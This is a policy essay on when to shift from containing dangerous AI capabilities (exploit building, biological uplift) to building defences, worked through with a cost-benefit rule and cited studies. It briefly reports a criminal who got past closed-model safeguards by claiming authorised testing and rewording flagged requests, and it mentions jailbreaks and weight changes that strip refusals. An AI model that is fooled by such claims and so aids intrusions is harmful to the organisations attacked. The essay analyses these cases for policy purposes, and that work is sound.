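| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | General help with hacking is beyond recall; exploit building at Mythos Preview's level is not |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | By the developer's own figures, the level may be public in two weeks |
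| About 28 August | Z.ai releases the weights | If those figures are right, containment has ended |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | An independent group confirms a large jump in ability |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its assessment | A second group, using some different tasks, finds the model close to Mythos Preview |
| 30 October | Epoch AI publishes its experiment | A small criminal group could afford to use it |

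An authority that required two independent evaluations and proof of an affordable attack would have reached its conclusion on 30 October, two months after the event. That delay is acceptable for deciding to stop spending money on containment, since a wrong decision would do a lot of harm, but it is too long to wait before starting to prepare. Z.ai's announcement on 14 August was enough reason to warn hospitals and software maintainers, because the warning would have done little harm even if the company had exaggerated.

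About 20 weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Most of that gap was probably the usual delay before an open-weight model catches up, rather than a result of Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic does not publish its weights, so its realistic alternative was to sell Mythos Preview as a closed model with safeguards. That might have let some criminals misuse the model and made it easier for competitors to copy, but the public still could not have downloaded it. Anthropic's decision mainly affected who could use the model during those 20 weeks. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights delayed their release by two weeks.

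Defenders used the time mostly to find flaws. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000, and Z.ai's partners and programmes found others. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair, and publishing the repair can itself show attackers where to look. Firefox and Chrome had both moved to weekly updates by the end of October, which shortens the patch gap, but a week is still longer than the less than two days that Epoch AI's model needed.

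## When does moving effort from containment to mitigation pay?

Firefox users would have been safer in October 2026 if security fixes had reached them in two days instead of a week. Delivering fixes faster takes engineers and money, and some of both could come from containment work, such as finding accounts that copy a closed model or checking where AI chips end up. Moving them makes sense if they would prevent more harm in defensive work than in another month of containment.

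### A rule for one more month

The comparison fits into one line. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it. An authority should keep up its effort to contain a named capability for another month as long as:

s · h(1 − q) > c + h · Δq · T

- h is the harm the capability would do in a month if it were freely available and there were no defences.
- q is the share of that harm that existing defences prevent.
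- s is the chance that the effort delays the spread by a month.
- c is what a month of restriction costs, including lost sales and research, and defenders who have to do without the model.
- Δq is the extra share of harm that the same staff and money would prevent if they worked on defences.
- T is the number of months that this extra protection would last.

Suppose a month of spread would do 100 units of harm without defences (h = 100), and existing defences prevent 20% of it, leaving 80. A month of restriction causes losses worth 15 units. The same resources could instead prevent another 2% of h each month for 24 months, or 100 × 0.02 × 24 = 48 units. A month of containment therefore sacrifices 63 units in total. If it has a 90% chance of delaying spread by a month, it avoids 72 units on average, so the authority should continue containment. At a 50% chance it avoids only 40, so the authority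 should move its people to defence. The break-even chance is about 79%.

Containment can therefore be worth giving up even when it is still more likely than not to work, because a month's delay helps only once and the new defences help every month for two years. The table varies one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Lowest chance of success (s) at which holding pays |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
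| The extra defences last 12 months | 49% |
| Monthly harm is 1,000 | 62% |
| Monthly harm is 20 | Never |
| Restriction costs 30 a month | 98% |
| Existing defences prevent 50% of the harm | Never |
| Containment uses nothing that defenders need (Δq = 0) | 19% |

Greater severity strengthens the case for containment only modestly. If the harm is ten times greater, the defences are also ten times more valuable, so the chance of success that containment needs falls only from 79% to 62%. A very dangerous capability is a reason to spend more on both containment and mitigation. Severity matters more when the harm is small, because the burden of restriction can then exceed the harm it prevents even if restriction is certain to work, which was roughly the problem with contact tracing for a mild influenza.

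Good defences also make it easier to let go. Tse and colleagues build this into their framework, in which the same model can fall above or below the risk threshold depending on how resilient society is when the developer releases it. (The table probably overstates the effect, because further gains get harder. If Δq fell to 0.01 once defences prevented half the harm, holding would pay above 78%, almost the same as at the start.)

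The switch doesn't have to be total, as the last row of the table shows. Keeping a model's weights private takes no engineers away from hospitals, so even a modest chance of delay justifies it. An authority should therefore apply the rule to each containment measure separately. It might stop paying investigators to chase copied models but keep asking developers not to publish. Once an open-weight model has reached the level, s is zero for all of these measures, so no effort to contain that level is worthwhile.

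The rule also assumes that a month's delay removes a month of harm, which fits a steady flow of attacks. If the harm comes as a single wave whenever the capability spreads, delay postpones the wave, and the gain is the size of the wave multiplied by the improvement in defences during the delay. For a wave of 500 units and defences that improve by two percentage points in a month, a month's delay prevents only 10 units of harm. China's exit from zero-COVID was mostly a postponed wave. AI hacking would probably produce a wave of attacks on flaws that users have not yet patched, followed by a steadier flow.

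### How long can restriction keep working?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for nonproliferation, and that case depends on a high s. It reports a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train models and the models' abilities. Computing power comes from chips, physical objects that only a few companies can make. Governments could license every sale of advanced chips, require notice of every resale and inspect data centres. Manufacturers could also add software that disables a chip outside its permitted country.

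They aim to keep model weights from terrorists and small rogue states. They don't try to keep them from a superpower, because they think that would take years, drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies employ, and probably fail. Given this aim, they consider the public release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction potentially much worse than theft by a rival government, because published weights are "irreversibly proliferated". They propose an international ban on releasing weights above certain levels of capability.

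Toner objects that s cannot stay high for a fixed level of capability, because reaching that level gets cheaper every year. She estimates that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. The number of developers also grows. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, trained with more computing power than GPT-3. To keep s at 90%, a government would have to watch more and smaller groups each year, so c would rise.

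Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restriction can gain a few months at most over widely available models. They say that gaining more time would require restricting open-weight models, then requiring approval for each release, and perhaps limiting where AI researchers can move. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop. They also call the strategy brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it and leave society with few other defences.

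These objections apply less to a ban on publishing weights than to chip tracking. Few developers are near the frontier at any time, so a government would have few to watch. But the ban has to bind all of them, and in 2026 a single company, Z.ai, ended containment of exploit building. Hendrycks and colleagues think self-interest could lead China and the United States to an agreement, as it did for nuclear, biological and chemical arms. That is possible, but those agreements took years, and open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking by only four to seven months. For hacking, s is therefore probably high for a few months after a capability first appears and low after that.

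### The adaptation buffer

Toner would still restrict access, but for a shorter time and a narrower purpose. She wants defenders to use the adaptation buffer, the period between learning what attackers will soon be able to do and attackers being able to do it. In the rule's terms, she would accept a modest cost of restriction (c) while the chance of delay (s) is good, and use the delay to raise the share of harm that defences prevent (q).

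Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new frontier models private for a while, as many already do. Better forecasting also lengthens it, by letting preparation start earlier. If a developer tests how much its models help a novice with a dangerous task, and finds that each model helps more than the last, governments can start preparing before any model is good enough to be dangerous. Forecasting has less of a downside than keeping models private because it doesn't require withholding a model from anyone.

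Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon think buffers are necessary but easy to waste, and they compare an unused buffer to China's years of zero-COVID. They proposed early access for important defenders a year before Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) they list the drawbacks of restricted access: it delays useful products, makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model, and separates organisations that have access from those that don't. Most of Glasswing's first members were large American firms, while hospitals, water companies and ports had neither the model nor the staff to use it.

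Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. For exploit building at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, the buffer lasted about 20 weeks. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models release timing using data that show software companies take an average of 63 days to fix a known flaw. Twenty weeks is a little more than twice that, which is enough time to repair many known flaws but not to replace hardware that may stay in service for decades.

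Landolt and colleagues ask how long defenders should have a new AI model to themselves. In their analysis, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

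When attackers and defenders both moved from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the model's scale. When only defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers were one AI model behind, attack frequency was 0.26. Defenders gained from having a better AI than attackers, but gained almost nothing from a better AI that attackers also had.

Landolt and colleagues estimated that the best head start for Mythos Preview was about 168 days, four weeks longer than the real one, but that number deserves little weight. The chances of success came from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on the same language model, and the researchers chose a penalty for delay that would make a limited head start best. With one flaw to fix instead of two, the best head start was only 12 weeks. They also assumed that attackers could not get a similar model elsewhere during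 the head start. Their finding that a lead helps more than shared progress is more credible, because it follows from the defender having more steps to complete.

### Who is actually delayed?

Restriction can also delay defenders. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders gain more than attackers from models that can hack, because defenders are more numerous, own more chips, and control the software, so they can check it before release. A skilled team can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds little to what it can do. Attackers who want AI can take an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. In the rule's terms, Saxe thinks s is close to zero, and c is large because restriction takes useful tools away from defenders.

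He would therefore sell the best hacking models widely as closed products, with monitoring. He would also have American companies publish the weights of stronger models. He accepts that this would make attackers more capable, but he thinks it would be riskier for democracies to run most of their servers on models that China indirectly controls.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer some historical support. Fuzzers, programs that look for software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs, have outperformed people at this for years. Anyone can download them, and they have become mainly a defensive tool. But Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the early internet went through a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

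The evidence from 2026 is less favourable to Saxe. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that new models sped up finding flaws but not fixing them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, warns that attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles. If repairs are the bottleneck, giving everyone the same model helps attackers first, as it did in Landolt and colleagues' simulations.

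Saxe also expected attackers to avoid closed models because providers watch for abuse. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions the safeguards flagged ten violations, and he got past each one by rewording the request. The case undermines Saxe's confidence in monitoring, but it doesn't support tighter restriction because, as Uren points out, nobody can tell a criminal's request from a security tester's without knowing the context. Uren wants governments to concentrate on defence.

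In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) calculates how much releasing a withheld model would help different users. Suppose a well-funded adversary would need six months on average to find a substitute, and a small hospital would need two years. If each one's chance of finding a substitute stays constant from month to month, the adversary has a 14% chance of still lacking one after a year, and the hospital has a 61% chance. Release would therefore make more difference to the hospital. But an unskilled criminal with no other way to get such a model would gain nearly the whole capability from its release. Whether release is wise depends largely on how many such criminals there are and how much harm they would do.

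Commey also gives the chance that a head start works, meaning that the chosen defenders install protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders install protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's main example, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and adversaries about a year (λ = 0.95). A head start of 20 weeks would then work 53% of the time. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps. An authority may therefore do better to speed up the defenders than to lengthen the head start.

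These rates are illustrative, and so is Commey's wider comparison of release policies. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start followed by publication in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. The share for controlled access ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely Commey let the inputs vary. The dispute over whom restriction delays will stay open until someone measures how long adversaries take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into installed protection, which nobody has yet done.

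### How much would better defences achieve?

People who favour resilience expect the extra protection (Δq) to be large and to last (T). Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses road safety as a precedent. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and less tolerance of drink-driving brought road deaths down from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

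Bernardi and colleagues add an argument about c, which is that restrictions usually block good uses along with bad ones. A model without virology knowledge is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to students and to scientists working on treatments. Defences avoid this problem because they don't restrict the model.

The weak point in this argument is the size of Δq. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, funding, and cooperation between many agencies and companies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. This is a problem for their position, because moving money to resilience achieves little if a government is bad at turning money into protection. With a Δq of 0.005 instead of 0.02, holding is the better choice in the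 example whenever containment has at least a 34% chance of success.

They answer that governments need to get better at this anyway, because AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses. Defences can also have benefits that the rule leaves out. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents, including accidents, may become a permanent feature of life. Offline backups, for example, help a hospital recover whether a criminal or a faulty AI agent wiped its records.

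How long defences last (T) depends on their type. IAPS cites a British government assessment that AI hacking capabilities double every four months, which would mean six doublings in two years. A repair for one flaw does nothing against the next flaw that a better model finds. Dividing a network into separate parts is likely to stay useful for longer, because it limits the damage however the attacker got in. The example's 24 months is reasonable for such structural changes but too long for most repairs.

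Critics of Kapoor and Narayanan think progress will be faster than the two expect. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. Fast progress would shorten T, which favours containment, but it would probably also help other developers catch up sooner, which lowers s. So it doesn't clearly favour either containment or mitigation.

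The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside restriction, and *Beyond the Binary* says preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern the models themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two rather than forever. Hendrycks and colleagues are a real exception, because they want indefinite control. Otherwise, people mostly disagree about how much effort to put into delay after the first few months.

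### Irreversibility, reversals and announcements

The rule accounts for only the next month, so it can lead an authority to give up on containment too soon. The authority can still move to mitigation a month later, but it cannot recall weights published in the meantime.

Suppose the best estimate of s is 70%. Holding for a month then avoids 56 units of harm but leads to 63, so under the rule the authority should move effort to mitigation. But suppose the true value is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, and the authority will learn which from a test due this month. Holding until then means an expected net loss of 7 units. If the value is 90%, each further month of holding gains 9 units, or about 28 over four months after allowing for the chance that containment fails. That result has a 50% chance, so the expected gain from waiting is about 14 units, which exceeds the loss of 7. The authority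 should therefore hold until it has the result. This reasoning applies only if a useful result is actually due. Without that condition, the possibility of learning more later would justify holding forever.

Frequent policy changes also do harm, because defenders can hardly plan around a tool that may become unavailable within weeks. According to Lawfare, in mid-2026 the Trump administration banned worldwide access to the Mythos model and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

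If the rule has a single break-even point of 79%, an estimate of 75% one month and 82% the next would send staff to new jobs and back again. Two thresholds with a gap between them prevent this. For example, an authority might move its staff when s falls below 70% and bring them back only if it rises above 90%. Commey also suggests listing in advance the events that should reopen a decision about release, including new weights from a foreign developer, a large fall in running costs, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and defenders' failure to install what they promised.

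Announcing a switch from containment to mitigation may speed up the capability's spread. Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge a release by the risk it adds to what people can already get. By that standard, an official statement that a capability is widespread gives every other developer a reason to publish. Each release may then look harmless, but Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. An authority can limit it by stating exactly which capability level it has stopped trying to contain, and that its policy on higher levels has not changed.

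### Too early or too late

In the example, an authority that gives up containment when s is 90% loses 9 units a month, and one that holds on when s is 50% loses 23. Holding on too long loses more each month, but the authority can give up at any time, whereas it may not be able to resume containment after giving up too early.

The harm from switching too early depends on how long containment would otherwise have lasted. In hacking, open-weight models have recently caught up with the frontier within four to seven months, so an authority that gave up on containment the day a capability appeared would lose a few months of it at most. Those months still matter, because defences are weakest then. If a capability could be contained for ten years, switching too early would do far more harm. This is one reason the answer may differ for biological weapons.

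A late switch is harder to notice, because the missing defences become apparent only when containment fails. In the example, keeping effort on containment for another six months at 50% would mean a loss of 138 units. The real loss could be higher, because defences take time to build. A water company that starts training its staff on the day of an open release will be unprotected for the first months, when attackers have the most unpatched flaws to exploit.

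Starting on defences while containment still works reduces the harm from both mistakes. If the authority then gives up containment too early, the capability does less harm, and if it holds on too long, at least some protection is already in place. Under the rule, the money spent on defences counts as taken from containment. But the first steps, such as finding out which hospitals have no offline backups, cost little compared with the harm from either mistake.

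### Misuse only

Toner's argument applies only to people who misuse AI, and so does the rule. Societies have long experience of new technologies that give criminals more power, and have usually adapted over time, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people. If an AI system escaped human control, we would have no record from which to estimate q, the share of harm that defences prevent, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help.

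She also exempts policies that aim at the most advanced systems instead of a fixed level of capability, such as export controls on chips.

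## Why might the answer differ for biological weapons?

For hacking, the case for shifting effort to defence becomes strong within months, because open-weight models soon catch up and software makers can repair flaws quickly. Defences against biological weapons take much longer to build, one successful attack could do far more harm, and an attacker needs much more than advice.

### Slower defences, larger losses

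Firefox users get security updates every week, but the UK approved its first COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Masks and cleaner indoor air work against pathogens nobody has seen before, so governments can invest in them before an attack, though stockpiling masks takes months and refitting buildings takes years.

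AI may speed up parts of the response to an outbreak. The UK government is setting up a laboratory to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely as computing power and free use of their models. Even if a model designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients.

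A cyberattack mostly harms the organisations it reaches and the people who depend on them, and victims with good backups can often recover. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further effort by the attacker, and one chosen for its effects could be worse than COVID-19.

Turning advice into a weapon also takes little work in hacking. An exploit is code, so a model that can explain one may also be able to write and run it. Someone who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time in a laboratory. The work can fail at any stage, and suppliers can refuse to help.

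### Was information ever the main barrier?

Sceptics think these physical obstacles have always mattered more than a lack of information. Their best example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories in the early 1990s. Its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, and it turned to chemical weapons instead. Much of what a model can explain is already in libraries. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) reports that OpenAI found a key risk with GPT-4 was its ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to non-experts. This can save an attacker time, but it doesn't provide laboratory skill.

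The usual reply is that a model, unlike a library, can help when an experiment goes wrong. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, while expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities. The number of people who try matters too. Aum was one group, but if AI encourages many more people to attempt an attack, one may succeed even if each has a small chance.

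Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, expects AI to help unsophisticated groups work at an expert level, but gives no measurements. In a response published with the essay, Qi Haotian argues that biological design tools are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, materials that cross borders and practical know-how shared online. This seems right, and it makes the sceptics' case less reassuring. If materials and skill are what stop people today, governments have more reason to control the materials, because AI may be making skill less of a barrier.

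### What studies of novices have found

Models clearly help novices with written work. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's safety tests, describes a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

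*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger effect. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI help. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

The benefit was much smaller in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of practical tasks in summer 2025. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, but with an uncertainty range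 of 0.74 to 2.62, the models might have made no difference or even made performance worse.

This trial is the best evidence for the sceptics, and it should lower confidence in results from written tests alone. But it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025. People can now download GLM-5.2, which is generally more capable than the models the participants used, though general ability is an imperfect guide to how well a model would help someone in a laboratory.

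Evidence from later in 2026 is mostly less direct. In April, *The New York Times* reported that chatbots had told scientists how to make and use biological weapons, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). This shows that safeguards failed, but it doesn't show that a novice could have carried out the instructions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October, notes that developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological attack as a credible concern. Their view is a judgement about risk rather than a measurement of it.

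### Safeguards on open-weight models

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions in July 2026. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models tested, but fewer than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure, even though it might set an attacker back. CAISI also tested the American models with their companies' outer filters, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. This comparison is fair for judging misuse, because attackers could also run GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

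The results understate the problem in one respect, because CAISI tried to get past the refusals only by rewording requests, not by changing the weights to remove the refusals. Pan and Cheng propose taxing developers according to the risk each model adds, which would give companies a reason to restrict the most dangerous models. A tax could influence future releases but not existing copies.

### Controls that outlast the model's release

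An attacker with a downloaded model's advice may still have to buy materials such as synthetic DNA, which many laboratories order online from specialised companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, check the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material, and investigate anything suspicious. Screening works the same way whether the customer got their plan from a textbook, a closed model or a downloaded one.

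Whether screening is containment or mitigation depends on how we define the capability. If the capability is expert advice, people already have it, and screening only reduces the harm. If it is the ability to make a biological weapon, screening is containment, because it keeps people from getting a part they still lack. The second definition seems more useful for biology, since a government can lose control of a model and still keep people from making the weapon.

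Screening has gaps, however. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the target were met and those shares applied independently, a buyer who picked a provider at random would face a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knew which providers didn't screen would face almost none. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that keep attackers from finding out which providers are lax.

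AI may weaken screening too. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that databases of known threats become less reliable when AI can design sequences that look unfamiliar but keep a dangerous function. Screening software therefore has to improve as the models do.

Governments can also limit access to sensitive biological data, such as datasets that would teach a specialised model which changes make a pathogen more dangerous. This could slow the development of new models, but it can't remove anything from a model that people have already downloaded, and leaked data are as hard to recall as leaked weights. The Star reports that the UK government is considering whether to intervene in how closely AI companies work with academic institutions that hold large genetic datasets.

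### What the law requires

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions attached to public funding, and mandatory regulation. The UK has so far chosen guidance, the US attaches conditions to funding, and the EU is considering regulation.

| Place | Status in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027 | Privately funded buyers |
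| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024, with legislation under consideration | No legal duty to screen |
| European Union | Part of a proposed Biotech Act, still under debate in July | No EU-wide duty until the act becomes law |

The US issued its new DNA screening policy on 5 November, replacing a framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Apart from limited offline use, new machines must not run any job that a verified system hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

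*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but criticised its limited coverage. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch. NIST's duties under the policy depend on funding that may not arrive.

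Congress could extend screening to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and the House has a similar bill, but neither had become law by mid-November. Major DNA suppliers support the Senate bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. They have a commercial reason to, since companies that screen must currently compete with others that save money by not screening.

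The European Commission included screening in its biotechnology proposal, according to ARI (2026), and the wider act was still under discussion in July, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*. National rules leave a gap because buyers can order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to the US.

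The cost of screening doesn't seem to be a good reason for delay. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK analysis that puts the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, but free screening software has already made compliance cheaper.

### Applying the rule

The rule for one more month of containment compares the harm a delay would avoid with the burden of restriction plus the protection the same resources could provide. For a biological capability, suppose a month of free availability without defences would do 1,000 units of expected harm, ten times the figure in the main hacking example. That could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an attack that does a million units of harm.

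Suppose also that existing defences prevent 20% of the harm, containment has a 50% chance of working, and a month of restriction costs 15 units. If the authority moved its effort to defence instead, it would prevent a further 0.2% of the harm each month for 24 months. With these invented numbers:

- holding avoids 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 400 units
- holding costs 15 + 1,000 × 0.002 × 24 = 63 units.

The authority should therefore hold even if containment has only an 8% chance of success, whereas the hacking example required a 79% chance.

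This result depends mainly on the assumption that extra effort on defence achieves little in the short term (Δq = 0.002), and less on the severity of biological weapons.

| Change to the biological example | Holding avoids | Holding costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 63 | Hold |
| Monthly harm is 100 instead of 1,000 | 40 | About 20 | Hold |
| Extra effort prevents 2% of the harm, as in the hacking example | 400 | 495 | Switch |
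| The extra protection lasts 20 years | 400 | 495 | Switch |
| Containment has a 5% chance of success | 40 | 63 | Switch |

If everything else stays the same, the authority should switch once the same resources could prevent more than about 1.6% of the harm, eight times the assumed figure. Nobody has measured how much they could prevent. The assumed figure is plausible for vaccines, because scientists can do only part of the work before they know the pathogen. It may be too low for masks, which a government can buy in advance, and for cleaner air in buildings, which could protect people for decades.

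The 50% chance of success also needs to be justified. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through the work, withholding other models at that level achieves nothing. Any chance of success then depends on screening and other controls on materials, and it could be well below 50% while much of the market isn't required to run checks. Keeping weights private still works for models that would help considerably more than those already public.

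A government that holds should still invest in defences. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help against natural outbreaks too. Screening and vaccine development mostly need different staff, so a government can expand one without taking people from the other.

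## Who decides, and what triggers already exist?

The rule for one more month of containment is useful only if somebody has the job of applying it. In public health somebody usually does, though often without a written rule for when to stop. In AI, several companies and agencies can tighten or relax a control, but each manages only part of the response.

### What a usable trigger needs

A trigger combines an indicator, a threshold, an action and someone with the authority to take that action. It should have a review date, so that someone checks later whether the reasons for the trigger still hold.

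Public Health England's February 2020 triggers did not specify who would decide. Community testing ended nearly two weeks after the first patient who seemed to fit one of the triggers.

A complete trigger for hacking might work like this, though the details are invented. If two independent groups find that an open-weight model can build browser exploits as well as Claude Mythos Preview, for less than $20,000 each including preparation, the minister responsible for cybersecurity has seven days to stop funding work to contain that level of ability and publish the reasons. The minister reviews the decision three months later. The seven-day deadline is meant to keep a reluctant minister from delaying the decision by asking for more tests. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, at about $17,000 per version, would have met the cost condition.

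### How health authorities decide

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, the Director-General of WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults an Emergency Committee of outside experts, but doesn't have to follow its advice. In July 2022, most of the committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway. The recommendations that come with a declaration expire after three months unless WHO renews them.

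Amendments that came into force in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". One of its criteria is that the disease has exceeded, or is at high risk of exceeding, the capacity of health systems in several countries. This criterion is more relevant to the switch than the count of affected regions that WHO used in 2009. The United States rejected the amendments.

Governments decide for themselves when to stop containing a disease and reassign staff. A WHO declaration isn't an instruction to stop containment, and WHO can't reassign a country's staff. In the UK, the chief medical officer advises and ministers decide, while in the United States a county can act alone, as Sacramento did. These offices don't guarantee a timely decision, as the UK's wait for WHO in March 2020 showed.

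### Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards

The closest thing to a written switch in AI is in the safety policies of the leading developers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards for that capability, on three conditions:

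- it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The third condition is easy to meet when the other model is open-weight. Users can remove all of GLM-5.3's safeguards, so almost any safeguard would be more protective. Under the framework, the advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could arguably use that judgment to accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause, and so without announcing the change.

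The framework is better at keeping its thresholds fixed, though its safeguards can change. It compares a model's help with biological weapons to what the tools available in 2021 could provide, so the same help still counts as dangerous after capable models become widespread.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the existing framework to its Astra model and found that the model had reached the highest hacking threshold and needed stronger safeguards. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few days, and OpenAI did not treat their release as a reason to relax the safeguards, probably because it could not have done so when Astra was so far ahead of GLM-5.3.

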